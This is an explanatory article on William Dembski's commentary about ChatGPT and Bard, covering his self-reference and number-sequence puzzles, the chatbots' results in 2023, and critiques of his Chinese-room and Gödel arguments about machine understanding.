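# William Dembski's Substack and blog commentary on ChatGPT and large language models

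## What has Dembski written about chatbots, and where?

William Dembski (born 1960) is an American mathematician and philosopher best known for defending intelligent design (ID), the claim that an intelligent cause best explains some features of life. Since December 2022 he has also written about chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Bard. Some pieces report conversations in which he quizzed the chatbots or argued with them, and others are essays on what machines can and cannot do. Some of this work is on Substack, a newsletter platform. He published the puzzles that drew the most attention before he started his Substack, on his own blog and at Mind Matters, a news site belonging to the Discovery Institute, the Seattle organization at the centre of the ID movement.

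### Dembski and intelligent design

Dembski earned a doctorate in mathematics from the University of Chicago in 1988 and one in philosophy from the University of Illinois Chicago in 1996. His philosophy thesis became *The Design Inference* (1998), a book about how to tell that something came about on purpose. The book argues that an event points to design when it is very improbable and also fits a pattern that one can describe independently of the event, a combination Dembski calls specified complexity. He uses Mount Rushmore as an example in *Can AI Accurately Portray Intelligent Design?* (2025), an interview on the podcast Intelligent Design the Future. Wind and erosion can explain the mountainside next to the monument, but not the carved faces. Intelligent design applies the same reasoning to genes and proteins.

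Scientists reject intelligent design (ID) as pseudoscience, and specified complexity has found almost no use outside the ID movement. In 2005 a US federal judge ruled in *Kitzmiller v. Dover* that ID is not science and barred a Pennsylvania school district from teaching it. In *Kitzmiller v. Dover Twenty Years On*, Dembski (2026) answers that a court cannot settle a scientific question. That is a fair point, but the main objection to ID never depended on the ruling. In *Intelligent Design, Testability, and Heuristics*, Lutz (2025) argues that a theory is testable if it affects which observations we should expect, and that ID fails this test.

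Dembski joined the Discovery Institute's Center for Science and Culture in 1996. He resigned in September 2016 and gave up his formal ties to the intelligent design community, then returned to it in 2021. He kept up his interest in artificial intelligence in the meantime. When the institute launched its Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence in July 2018, the center's director, Robert Marks, read out remarks Dembski had written for the occasion. Dembski is now a distinguished fellow there. The center supports Mind Matters and describes human exceptionalism as an "enduring truth", so the site is hardly neutral on whether machines can think. In April 2026 Dembski became the first Distinguished Scholar of Mathematics and Philosophy of Science at Cornerstone University, a Christian university in Michigan.

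### Why machine intelligence matters to a design theorist

The design argument treats intelligence as a distinct kind of cause, able to do what chance and physical law cannot. In his Substack essay *The Philosophy of Intelligent Design*, Dembski describes the view of mind that accompanies this argument. He writes that most people in the intelligent design community think of the designer as a mind that can produce meaningful patterns but is not itself an arrangement of parts. A computer is clearly an arrangement of parts, so this view of mind would be much less appealing if a computer could understand and reason.

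A thinking machine would undermine the idea that mind is separate from mechanism, which Dembski was defending long before ChatGPT. It would not refute ID outright, because people design computers, and a defender of ID could reply that such a machine only shows how much intelligence it takes to build one. In 1998 Dembski moderated a discussion at which the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that machines would match and then exceed human cognition. Dembski responded with an article in the magazine *First Things*, "Are We Spiritual Machines?"

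Dembski also has a more practical interest in chatbots, since many people now learn what ID is by asking one. He has complained for years about Wikipedia, where he says editors undo his corrections to the article about him. In the Intelligent Design the Future interview, he hoped that chatbots would offer a way around those editors. He expects their default answer to repeat Wikipedia's account, but a user can ask for the case for ID as a sympathizer would make it.

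### How a chatbot produces an answer

ChatGPT and Bard run on large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, trained to predict text. During training, the network predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a stretch of text, and a computer adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. This process repeats over an enormous amount of text. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on ratings of answers, so that it replies to a question instead of continuing the document.

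When someone types a question, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the network on the longer text to get the next one. The basic procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true, which helps explain why chatbots hallucinate, or present falsehoods as fact. Newer systems can search the web and write out long chains of reasoning before they reply, but they still generate text one token at a time.

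Dembski describes the process in much the same way in the podcast, and sensibly concludes that the wording of a prompt steers the answer, because each new token depends on the whole prompt. He compares this to leading a witness in court. His own prompts may have steered the answers in his transcripts in the same way.

Dembski's expectations came from an older kind of AI. He sat in on an AI course in the early 1980s and did most of his programming in Lisp, then the field's standard language. He often mentions ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program that played a therapist by turning the user's own words back into questions. He told Intelligent Design the Future that he had not expected LLMs. He had thought the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation, would be a problem "forever", but by July 2025 he believed an LLM could pass it. He called LLMs the biggest thing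 to happen in AI in his roughly 45 years of following it. Still, he found the achievement less impressive once he knew how they worked, because the models need nearly everything people have ever written, whereas a child learns to talk from very little.

### The Chinese room and abduction

Two ideas from philosophy recur in his commentary. One is the Chinese room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols. The person receives written questions in Chinese and follows the rules to produce fluent answers, without understanding any of it. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. He was one of Kurzweil's respondents at the 1998 discussion. About 25 years later, Dembski wrote that ChatGPT "really is just a big Chinese room".

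The other is abduction, or inference to the best explanation, which means reasoning from an observed effect to its most likely cause, as a doctor reasons from symptoms to a disease. Abduction is difficult because several explanations usually fit the same facts. Dembski centred his case on it when he reviewed Erik Larson's book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) in a series of posts at Mind Matters. He argued that computers cannot perform abductive inferences and most likely never will. His own theory, ID, relies on the same kind of inference, reasoning from patterns in living cells to a mind behind them.

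### From the first dialogue to the Substack

Dembski tried ChatGPT within weeks of its release, and Mind Matters published the exchange in December 2022 as *An Intelligent Design Debate With a Chatbot*. ChatGPT responded that no scientific evidence supports intelligent design and attributed the genetic code to natural selection acting on random mutations. Dembski objected that selection needs living things and that living things need the code, so selection cannot have produced it. ChatGPT then returned an error message, and Mind Matters announced that he had stumped the chatbot. That claim is a stretch, because the message looked like a routine technical error and gave the address of OpenAI's help center in case the problem persisted. Dembski's objection was reasonable to raise, but biologists reply that selection can act on anything that copies itself with variation, including molecules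 that came before cells.

"How to Break ChatGPT" reports an exchange of 8 May 2023, and "Moving On to Breaking Google's Bard" reports one of 18 May. Both present self-reference puzzles, in which the chatbot must identify the true sentences in a list of sentences about one another. Both chatbots failed, which Dembski took as a sign that they lacked understanding.

Later that year Dembski published a reassessment, which Mind Matters ran as "ChatGPT is Getting More Impressive". He reported that ChatGPT now passed most puzzles of the same kinds, but he still held that human intelligence is "qualitatively different". The reassessment most likely dates from the summer or early autumn. Mind Matters, in its list of pieces about Dembski, places it after the Bard post and before an essay on chatbots and inference to the best explanation, which he had put on his blog by mid-September 2023. In that essay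 he compares ChatGPT's skill at finding explanations to the skill of Stockfish, a chess program, and so grants a skill that he had earlier expected computers never to have.

On 18 and 19 September 2023, Dembski asked ChatGPT for the single best explanation of life's origin. Mind Matters' *When ChatGPT Talks Science* (2023) gives the exchange at length. ChatGPT began with abiogenesis, the view that life arose from simple chemicals. Dembski rejected that answer for lack of detail and told it to do better. Over the next rounds, ChatGPT's suggestions included life arriving from space, a universe finely tuned for life, a list of ten hypotheses, panpsychism (the idea that mind is a basic property of matter) and the multiverse. He rejected them all. In the eleventh round, he asked it to guess which widely held explanation he had in mind, and it named divine creation. Intelligent design came up only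 in the thirteenth round, when Dembski named it himself.

Dembski compared the experience to "pulling teeth" and saw bias in it. The transcript shows that ChatGPT's default answers follow mainstream science, but it provides little evidence about how life began. Each time Dembski dismissed an answer, he also asked for a different one, and a system trained to be helpful will keep supplying answers, including sillier ones.

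Two essays on broader themes came next. "Will Digital Inbreeding Be the End of AI?" predicts that models will degenerate if they train on their own output. "Artificial General Intelligence as an Idol for Destruction", from early 2024, attacks the belief that we will soon have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across all intellectual tasks.

Dembski's earliest dated posts on his Substack are from 4 April 2024, eleven months after the puzzles, and they are a Cold War joke and a story about a family friend. His posts on education there begin the following day, which suggests that he opened the newsletter that week. Its menu includes a section called "ID and AI", but the newsletter covers many subjects. Of the twelve posts that Dembski published there between mid-April and late October 2025, only one has AI in its title. The others include interviews,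 book recommendations, a proposal for college admissions and a long complaint about Google.

Dembski also continued to write for Mind Matters, which published his essay *Can We Trust Large Language Models?* (2024) in April. On 23 June he asked GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, to compare ID with SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. According to Mind Matters' *Dembski Asks the Chatbot* (2024), the model rated SETI as testable and ID as falling short. Dembski called this "special pleading", because ID can at least point to real biological systems while SETI has yet to find a signal. But pointing to real systems does not make a theory testable. SETI researchers can say what sort of signal would count as a detection, even if none ever arrives, and Dembski accepted this in the podcast a year later. His better argument is that ID proponents look for signs of intelligence by similar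 reasoning, so ID deserves the same standard. Lutz and others dispute whether ID can meet it.

### From 2025 onwards

The podcast interview went out in two parts, on 28 and 30 July 2025. The second, Intelligent Design the Future's *Bill Dembski* (2025), covers hallucination and the need to verify chatbots' output. On 4 October Dembski posted "Edification vs. Enhancement" on Substack, an essay in favour of using AI in schools, and Mind Matters reran it in three parts.

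A reply at Mind Matters (2025) that December, this time from his own side, agreed that education needs rescuing but faulted him for assuming that chatbots are trustworthy sources for students. It added that mathematicians in particular have trouble seeing the dangers of LLMs. In January 2026 Dembski, who had set out to break ChatGPT in 2023, defended its use against a colleague, the digital technology critic Doug Smith, in "Anti-AI Absolutism". In March he published a comic basketball story at Mind Matters with a note disclosing that he had used AI to develop it.

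In *The Philosophy of Intelligent Design*, posted on Substack some time after October 2025, Dembski returns to the first question he put to chatbots, whether ID is a scientific theory. Google's AI Overview, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok all answered that it is not by mainstream standards, though ChatGPT's answer was the most nuanced. Dembski then told ChatGPT to answer its own criticisms as a well-informed ID proponent would, and it produced a long, fluent defence. He took this to mean that the scientific basis of ID may be "all there" in the models, obscured by hostile material that acts as noise. The defence shows that ChatGPT has absorbed the arguments that he and his colleagues have published for decades, but it is not evidence that those arguments are sound, since ChatGPT had argued against ID just as fluently one prompt earlier.

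## How did the chatbots do on his tests?

The December 2022 dialogue about ID was more an argument than a test, but Mind Matters counted the error message that ended it as a win for Dembski. Dembski (2022), in *Dialogue with ChatGPT on Intelligent Design*, only called the ending interesting and noted that the last output was in red.

The red lettering suggests that the error message came from the website, not from the language model that writes ChatGPT's answers. The website displays its own messages when something breaks, for instance when a server has too much traffic. The site was very busy at the time. More than a million people signed up in its first five days, according to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, whose figure appears on the blog Legal Insurrection. A hard question doesn't crash the model, which writes a bad answer if it doesn't have a good one, so the error is no evidence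 either way about what ChatGPT understood. Dembski could have checked whether ChatGPT had a reply by sending the question again, but neither account mentions a second try.

### The self-reference puzzles of May 2023

Dembski (2023) reports a proper test in *How to Break ChatGPT*, a post on his blog that Mind Matters reran. On 8 May he gave GPT-4 five short sentences and asked which "has a truth value and is in fact true". A sentence has a truth value if it is true or false, which rules out commands and questions.

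| No. | Sentence | Words | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The fifth sentence does not exist. | 6 | False |
| 2 | The second sentence has four words. | 6 | False |
| 3 | Ignore this sentence. | 3 | None (command) |
| 4 | Is this sentence true? | 4 | None (question) |
| 5 | This is the fifth sentence. | 5 | True |

GPT-4 copied the sentences into a numbered list and then picked sentence 2, saying that it "accurately states that it has four words". Sentence 2 has six words. The right answer was sentence 5, which GPT-4 had just listed beside the numeral 5.

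A correspondent pointed out to Dembski that anything with six words also has four, so sentence 2 is true on a generous reading. Dembski conceded this but replied that GPT-4 was still wrong to leave out sentence 5. The correspondent then changed sentence 2 to say "exactly four words" and tried again. ChatGPT picked sentence 4, explaining that its truth depends on whether its answer is yes or no. That is a worse mistake, because sentence 4 is a question, and a question is neither true nor false. Dembski labels this reply "ChatGPT" and the one he got himself "ChatGPT4", so the correspondent may have been using a weaker model.

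Dembski blamed self-reference, but GPT-4 recognized that sentence 2 is about itself and simply miscounted its words. Miscounting doesn't so easily explain its failure to mention sentence 5, although the question invites a single answer by asking which sentence "has" a truth value and "is" true.

Ten days later, on 18 May, Dembski gave Bard six sentences and asked which had truth values and which were true. The exchange appears in Mind Matters' *Moving On to Breaking Google's Bard*.

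| No. | Sentence | Words | Correct value | Bard's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | This is the first sentence. | 5 | True | Left out |
| 2 | Ignore this sentence. | 3 | None | Left out |
| 3 | Why are these sentences being written down? | 7 | None | Left out |
| 4 | The second sentence has exactly three words. | 7 | True | False |
| 5 | The fifth sentence has at least twenty words. | 8 | False | True |
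| 6 | (Shortened) All six sentences have fewer than 20 × 20 words. | 14 | True | False |

Bard got sentences 4, 5 and 6 backwards and overlooked sentence 1. It counted 5 words in the second sentence, 22 in the fifth and 36 in the first five together, when the correct counts are 3, 8 and 30. It then correctly calculated that twenty times twenty is 400, but said that 36 is more than 400. Even with its wrong total, Bard should have marked sentence 6 true.

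Dembski was right to call this a dreadful performance, but much of it has little to do with self-reference. Sentence 4 describes another sentence, and comparing 36 with 400 is plain arithmetic.

### Number sequences

Dembski returned to the subject in September and mentioned two earlier pieces in which he had broken ChatGPT. One must be the piece with the five-sentence puzzle, and the other is very likely a post on number sequences, a task he says ChatGPT still couldn't do in September. Another blog reposted *Breaking ChatGPT* (2023) on 30 May, so he had run those tests by then.

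Dembski's *Breaking ChatGPT* presents four strings of digits, written without spaces or commas, that GPT-4 tried to continue and got wrong. The string 3471016213040, for example, comes from adding the prime numbers (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) to the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3 and so on, each the sum of the two before it). The sums are 3, 4, 7, 10, 16, 21, 30 and 40, and the next is 23 + 34 = 57. GPT-4 treated the string as a list of positions in the digits of pi and answered 24.

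Dembski left the other three patterns as exercises and gave only the digits that come next. The following rules produce his answers:

- **111121112211312211331122211** is a variant of the look-and-say sequence, in which each term describes the one before it: 1 becomes "one 1", or 11, and 11 becomes "two 1s", or 21. Here every other term is written backwards. The terms run 1, 11, 12, 1112, 2113, 122113, 31122211, and the next is 13213221. GPT-4 recognised the look-and-say idea but missed the twist.
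- **271828394274528731641187875644998090** splits into blocks of six digits. Adding 123456 and 234567 in turn, digit by digit and without carrying, takes 271828 to 394274 and then to 528731. The next block is 122557.
- **314152718262820442642464088428** splits into blocks of five. Each block doubles the one two places back, again without carrying, so 31415 gives 62820. The next block is 48280.

Dembski says he made the puzzles "reasonably difficult", and many educated people would fail all four. He doesn't report trying them on anyone. He began the string in six-digit blocks with the first digits of the constant *e*, partly to mislead GPT-4. His better complaint is that GPT-4 made up a pattern each time and explained it confidently, without ever answering that it couldn't find one. When he asked for the next five digits of the last string, it gave only four, 8225.

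### The September retest

In *ChatGPT Is Becoming Increasingly Impressive in Real Time*, Dembski reports a second round of tests, again with GPT-4. He ran them on 11 September 2023, four months after the five-sentence puzzle, according to a follow-up he wrote the next day. This time ChatGPT passed nearly everything.

The new self-reference puzzle had seven sentences and was harder than the one from May:

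1. "This is a sentence."
2. The previous sentence was the first.
3. "This is the third sentence."
4. Beethoven was a better composer than Mozart.
5. Sentences 2 and 3 together have fewer words than three times the number in sentence 1.
6. "This sentence is false."
7. Swapping sentences 3 and 5 would make the third sentence false.

ChatGPT marked sentences 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 as true. It called sentence 4 a matter of opinion and sentence 6 a paradox, because if it is true then it is false, and if it is false then it is true. Sentence 5 is true because, in Dembski's wording, sentence 2 has six words and sentence 3 has five, which makes 11, and three times the four words of sentence 1 is 12. Sentence 7 is also true. After sentences 3 and 5 swap places, the 20-word sentence 5 comes third, so the second and third sentences have 26 words in total and sentence 5's claim becomes false. If "the third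 sentence" instead means the original sentence 3, that sentence now comes fifth and is also false. Dembski was right that ChatGPT "nailed it," though it skipped the counting for sentence 7.

He then gave ChatGPT a puzzle in which a mouse and a whale trade sizes, and they and an alligator each eat the next smaller animal. ChatGPT answered correctly that the alligator eats the tiny whale and the giant mouse eats the alligator. Dembski recalls that it used to struggle with such resizing problems, but his May posts contain no example to compare this answer with.

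The next problem concerned a hospital that assigns patients at random to ten operating rooms. In nine rooms, surgical mistakes kill 0.1 percent of patients, and in the tenth they kill 5 percent. Dembski offered two explanations, that the tenth room plays smooth jazz while the others play classical music, or that a deranged orderly is pumping an opioid into its ventilation. He hit enter before typing the question, but ChatGPT compared the explanations anyway and found the opioid "far more plausible". That answer is sensible, but the problem was easy because the jazz explanation is so implausible.

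Dembski had meant the question as a test of abduction, but his colleagues raised a related objection, pointing out that choosing between two ready-made explanations is much easier than thinking of one. So the next day he set a harder test, which is given in full in *Inferring the Best Explanation via Artificial Intelligence* (Dembski, 2023). A pianist playing in a honky-tonk suddenly has to stop. His best friend puts a gun to his head, the pianist thanks him and plays on, and nobody in the room minds. The explanation is that the pianist had hiccups and the friend scared them away.

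ChatGPT first suggested a rare medical condition in which the pianist freezes and only a jolt of fear can free him. After Dembski supplied the word "hiccups", ChatGPT explained the whole story. The first guess is more impressive, because the hint gives away most of the answer and that guess had already identified the gun as a remedy the regulars knew about. Bard suggested that the friend was protecting the pianist or helping him express himself. Even after the hint, its reply questioned why anyone would think a gun would help. Dembski tried Bard again on 18 October and found it "still hopeless".

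The retest also included a joke that Dembski first heard in 1984. In it, a voice on a plane tells the passengers that no human pilots are aboard and that there is nothing to "worry about, worry about, worry about". ChatGPT correctly identified the repetition as a sign of a glitch in a supposedly flawless system and described this as ironic. Dembski scored the answer as another success, which was slightly generous because ChatGPT never identified the story as a joke. The joke is also so old that it was probably in the training data.

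The last question was about roulette. An American wheel has 38 pockets, and Dembski asked for the probability that the number 15 comes up 50 times or fewer in 3,800 spins. ChatGPT set up the binomial formula correctly:

P(X ≤ 50) = Σ C(3800, k) × (1/38)^k × (37/38)^(3800−k), summed from k = 0 to k = 50

C(3800, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the spins land on 15. On average, 15 comes up 100 times, with a standard deviation of √(3800 × 1/38 × 37/38), or about 9.9. Fifty is about five standard deviations below the average, and the probability is roughly 1.7 in 100 million. ChatGPT never produced that figure, and when Dembski pressed for it, ChatGPT replied that the calculation was too laborious. He guessed that ChatGPT was now drawing on mathematical software such as Wolfram's, but such software would have returned the number instantly.

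Number sequences remained the exception. Dembski says ChatGPT could continue 2, 4, 6, 8 but not the harder sequences that people handle well. He gives no new examples and no evidence of how well people do on such sequences. He adds that ChatGPT might soon learn to continue the harder ones too.

### Weaknesses in the method

Dembski's tests are easy to check, because he printed nearly all the prompts and replies. He also deserves credit for publishing results that went against what he had argued in May. But the tests are too informal to measure how good the chatbots were or how much they had improved.

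As far as the posts show, Dembski gave ChatGPT each prompt only once, and he repeated only the hiccups story, with Bard. A chatbot normally picks its tokens partly at random, so it can fail a puzzle on one try and pass it on the next. He says that ChatGPT "consistently" failed self-reference puzzles over several months, but *How to Break ChatGPT* prints only one of his own exchanges. He chose the examples and marked the answers himself. He also had no human results for comparison, which matters most for the number sequences.

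In September he wrote new puzzles instead of repeating the old ones, so ChatGPT couldn't have picked up the answers from his earlier posts. But nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the choice of puzzles. Running the old and new puzzles together, ten times each, would have taken an evening and answered much of that question.

Thrush, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *I am a Strange Dataset*, ran the sort of test that Dembski's puzzles suggest. They wrote 200 pairs of sentences that describe themselves, with one true and one false sentence in each pair. For example, "The penultimate word in this sentence is" becomes true if the next word is "is", and false if the next word is "sentence". The models had to judge whether finished sentences were true, and to favour the true ending over the false one. Guessing would score 50 percent. People with no training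 scored 89 to 93 percent, GPT-4 scored in the 60s, and the other models scored close to chance.

So Dembski had noticed a real weakness, since GPT-4 was much worse than people at this kind of language. The study, which appeared in January 2024, also makes it risky to treat his single success in September as proof that ChatGPT had mastered self-reference. But unlike Dembski, Thrush and colleagues included a control. They rewrote 95 of the examples so that each statement described a different sentence, and the models did badly on those too. GPT-4 seemed to do especially badly on self-reference, but much of the difficulty lay in reasoning about words and sentences in general.

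### Why the early models miscounted

A popular explanation for the word-counting errors is that models process text as tokens, which do not line up with letters. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) gives the example of "strawberry". If a model can't identify how many r's are in the token "str", it will get the total wrong however well it counts. GPT-4 made such mistakes even when it worked step by step.

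*LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024), however, reports that splitting the word into single letters, each its own token, did not fix the errors. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) compared eight models on 10,000 words and found that mistakes had nothing to do with how common a word or token was. They depended mainly on how many letters the word had, and especially on how many of its letters appeared more than once. This suggests the counting itself is a large part of the problem.

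This research is about letters, while Dembski's puzzles involve counting words. Short, common English words are usually one token each, so tokenization is a weak explanation for GPT-4's mistake about "The second sentence has four words". Difficulty with counting is a better explanation, because a model that answers immediately has to reach the total without writing anything down.

Writing out the steps helps because the model can build on what it has already written. After writing "6 + 5", it can easily continue with 11. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which explicit reasoning, rather than a larger model or extra training, reliably got models to count letters correctly. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) hypothesizes that the reasoning may build up a running count that a direct answer lacks.

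Dembski's own transcripts fit this account well. In May, Bard gave its verdicts before its word counts, so the counts could only justify answers it had already given. GPT-4 declared sentence 2 true without counting anything. In September, ChatGPT wrote out the word counts for sentence 5, multiplied and added them, and then gave its verdict.

Dembski noticed the change and suspected that extra processing was expanding his prompts so that the answers took "a methodical form". Training on worked solutions could have the same effect, and so can a user's instructions. *ChatGPT (4) can do 3-digit multiplication* (2023), a blog post published less than two weeks before the retest, gives the model worked examples in which 59 + 82 becomes 50 + 80 + 9 + 2, then asks it to solve new problems in the same format.

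### Pattern-finding since 2023

At the end of the retest, Dembski mentions a professor whose final exam ChatGPT had passed with only a C, and wonders how it would do a year later. One such comparison already existed. Aaronson recounts in *On overexcitable children* that ChatGPT got a D on a midterm by the economist Bryan Caplan, who bet that no AI would earn A's on his exams before 2029. GPT-4 earned an A three months later.

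Chatbots took longer to learn to find patterns. The best-known test of this skill is ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Like the strings of digits that Dembski asked GPT-4 to continue, the puzzles require inferring an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, which GPT-4 couldn't do. Chollet and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, reported a score of 3 percent for OpenAI's o3, a model built to reason at length before answering. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent, according to the ARC Prize result that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Dembski's guess that chatbots would soon learn to find patterns was a good one, though it took them about three years.

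## Do such failures show that machines cannot understand?

Dembski drew a different conclusion from each of the May puzzles. In *How to Break ChatGPT*, on his own blog, he argued roughly as follows:

1. ChatGPT keeps failing at self-reference.
2. A system that understood the sentences wouldn't fail in this way.
3. So ChatGPT doesn't understand them, and is just a big Chinese room.

He left step 2 unstated. Ten days later, in the Bard post at Mind Matters, he offered an argument about formal systems, meaning fixed sets of axioms with rules for deriving further statements from them:

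1. ChatGPT and Bard fail at self-reference.
2. They fail because they are formal systems, and Kurt Gödel showed that formal systems can't get outside themselves.
3. People can get outside such systems, an ability Dembski calls "self-transcendence".
4. So people are probably not formal systems, and machines seem "destined never to achieve" what people have.

Dembski's use of the Chinese room argument concerned one chatbot. The Gödel argument is much more ambitious, because it sets a permanent limit on machines of this kind.

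### Searle's room makes no mistakes

In Searle's thought experiment, the person in the room answers as well as a native speaker, because Searle wanted to show that a program could get all the behaviour right and still understand nothing. ChatGPT's mistakes therefore add nothing to his case, since bad Chinese from the room would only show that the rulebook was bad. ChatGPT's success in September doesn't refute Searle either, because his argument already assumes that the answers are good.

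Dembski has to choose between treating performance as evidence about understanding and accepting Searle's argument that it isn't. If it is evidence, ChatGPT's successes in September count in its favour just as its failures in May count against it. In September Dembski praised the successes but didn't revisit what he had said about understanding.

Dembski's argument is stronger without Searle. A teacher who sees a pupil miscount the words in a short sentence can reasonably suspect that the pupil hasn't understood the question. GPT-4's answers in May justified a similar suspicion, but only about that model and that kind of task.

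### Replies to Searle

Searle's argument is also disputed. According to the systems reply, the understanding belongs to the whole system of person, rulebook and notes, not to the person alone. Searle answered that the person could memorize the rulebook, do all the work mentally and still not understand a word of Chinese. Some defenders of the reply respond that the memorized program would support a second mind, separate from the person's own.

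Proponents of the robot reply concede that symbols alone aren't enough, and propose giving the computer cameras and limbs to connect its words to things. Searle said that the camera signals would be more meaningless symbols to the person in the room. In the brain simulator reply, a hypothetical program copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle answered that a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. But a simulated calculator really does add, and understanding may be more like adding than like a storm.

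Philosophers still disagree about whether LLMs understand. The philosopher Paul Thagard rated the leading AI systems poorly in a 2021 book and expected the gaps to take centuries to fill. In *AI Boom or Doom?*, Thagard (2026) writes, "I have never been so wrong so fast," and describes the new models as intelligent beings. He cites what they can do, such as passing medical and bar exams and translating between English and a hundred other languages. No such list would persuade Searle. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, has instead based his argument on how the models learn. He argues that predicting text really well requires a model of the world the text describes. For instance, working out who committed the murder in a detective story helps to predict the murderer's name on the last page.

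In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) deny that LLMs understand or reason at all. On their account, an LLM learns which words tend to follow which, and its output resembles reasoning because its training text is full of human reasoning. This is a fair description of the training, but it doesn't settle what the network had to learn in order to predict words well. It may have come to understand some of the text, just as some students get good exam marks by understanding the subject.

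### What Gödel's theorem requires

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, shows that a formal system cannot prove every arithmetical truth if it is consistent, contains enough arithmetic, and has axioms that a machine can list and rules that a machine can apply.

Gödel gave each formula and each proof a code number, so that statements about numbers could also be statements about proofs. He then constructed a statement G that amounts to "F cannot prove this statement". If F proved G, F could also prove that G is provable, which contradicts G. So if F is consistent, it can't prove G, which means G is true.

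Gödel's theorem limits what a formal system can prove, not what it can refer to. Dembski cites the theorem to explain why machines have trouble with self-reference, but Gödel's proof works only because arithmetic can express statements about its own proofs.

It is also unclear whether the theorem applies to what a chatbot writes. A computer runs the network by fixed rules, but the sentences it produces are likely continuations of a text, not theorems, and they sometimes contradict each other. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) credits Alan Turing with recognizing that a theorem about consistent systems doesn't apply to a machine that may make mistakes.

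The puzzles themselves need nothing outside any system. A short program could check "The second sentence has four words" in four steps:

1. Split the text into sentences and number them.
2. Fetch sentence 2.
3. Count its words, which gives six.
4. Compare six with four and mark the claim false.

The procedure is the same when the sentence the program fetches is the one it is checking. For "This sentence is false," the program must also try both truth values; it finds that neither works and reports a paradox. The hard part for a machine is turning ordinary English into these steps, which takes skill with language. None of the sentences is about the chatbot or its software, so Dembski has confused a sentence that refers to itself with a system that reasons about itself.

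When Dembski retested ChatGPT in September, he again introduced self-reference as a "Goedelian challenge", then reported that it had passed, without explaining how it could do so despite Gödel's theorem. If the theorem had explained the failures in May, no amount of training could have fixed them.

Dembski may have had in mind a related result by the logician Alfred Tarski, who showed that a sufficiently rich formal language can't define truth for its own sentences. The definition has to come from a richer language, called a metalanguage. *The non-algorithmic side of the mind* (2012) uses this idea to argue that people differ from machines because people have the metalanguage in which they discuss the machine, while the machine has only the language it works in. But programmers can give a machine the rules of a metalanguage too. In 1986, for example, the computer scientist Natarajan Shankar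 had a computer check a full proof of Gödel's theorem.

### Lucas and Penrose

The philosopher John Lucas published a more careful version of the Gödel argument in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed it in books from 1989 onwards. Suppose that some consistent machine F can prove everything in arithmetic that you can. Gödel's method produces a statement G that F can't prove, yet you can see that G is true. So F can't prove everything you can. The same reasoning works against any other machine, and Lucas concluded that minds are not machines.

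The standard reply is that you can know G is true only if you know F is consistent. Gödel's proof establishes that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this conditional too. We may have good reason to believe that a small, familiar system is consistent. But F is supposed to match a whole human mind, so we would have to establish our own consistency. The logician Stanisław Krajewski argues in *Humans, Machines, and Gödel* (2020) that we can't. He also presents a theorem showing that anyone who applied Lucas's method systematically would end up in contradiction.

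Lucas answered that anyone who proposes F as a model of his mind has to say whether F is consistent. If it is, Lucas can assert G. If it isn't, then by the usual rules of logic F will prove everything, including 2 + 2 = 5, and Lucas's mind doesn't do that. His opponent therefore supplies the assumption of consistency, and Lucas doesn't have to prove it. Penrose adds that mathematicians can correct their mistakes and should be able to know their own methods of proof.

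But a machine could also make mistakes and correct them, without deriving every statement from its first contradiction. We might be machines of that kind and be unable to find out exactly which one we are.

Penrose later tried to do without an outside guarantee of consistency. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes the central step. Suppose I am a formal system F. I trust my own reasoning, so I also trust F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F. The Gödel statement for F′ must then be true, though F′ can't prove it. But I worked this out from the assumption that I am F, and F′ should be able to prove whatever I can work out from that assumption. So I am not F. The weak point is that I trust my own reasoning without limit, even about truth, where doing so leads to paradoxes such as "This sentence is false".

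According to Yong Cheng's *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019), most philosophers and logicians find both men's arguments unconvincing, though they disagree about what is wrong with them. Gödel himself concluded more cautiously that either no algorithm can capture the human mathematical mind or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve, but he couldn't prove either possibility.

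Even if Lucas were right, his argument would not support Dembski's use of the puzzles because, like Searle's, it would apply equally to a machine that solved all of them.

### Can computers infer the best explanation?

Dembski had a stronger case with abduction, because computers really were bad at it. A review from the Independent Institute, a US think tank, reduces Erik Larson's 2021 book to two premises, that human-level intelligence requires abduction and that no one knows how to program it. Larson knew that researchers had tried, but in TechTalks' *Abductive inference* (2021), he dismisses the logic programs of the 1980s and 1990s as a form of deduction and later probabilistic models as a form of induction.

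In Mind Matters' *Artificial Intelligence*, Dembski called Larson's case "devastating". He explained that any fact has a virtually infinite range of possible explanations, that people somehow pick out the few relevant ones, and that nobody knew how to make a computer do this. Larson allowed that someone might find out how. Dembski was more pessimistic, and titled a later post in the series *Why Computers Will Likely Never Perform Abductive Inferences*.

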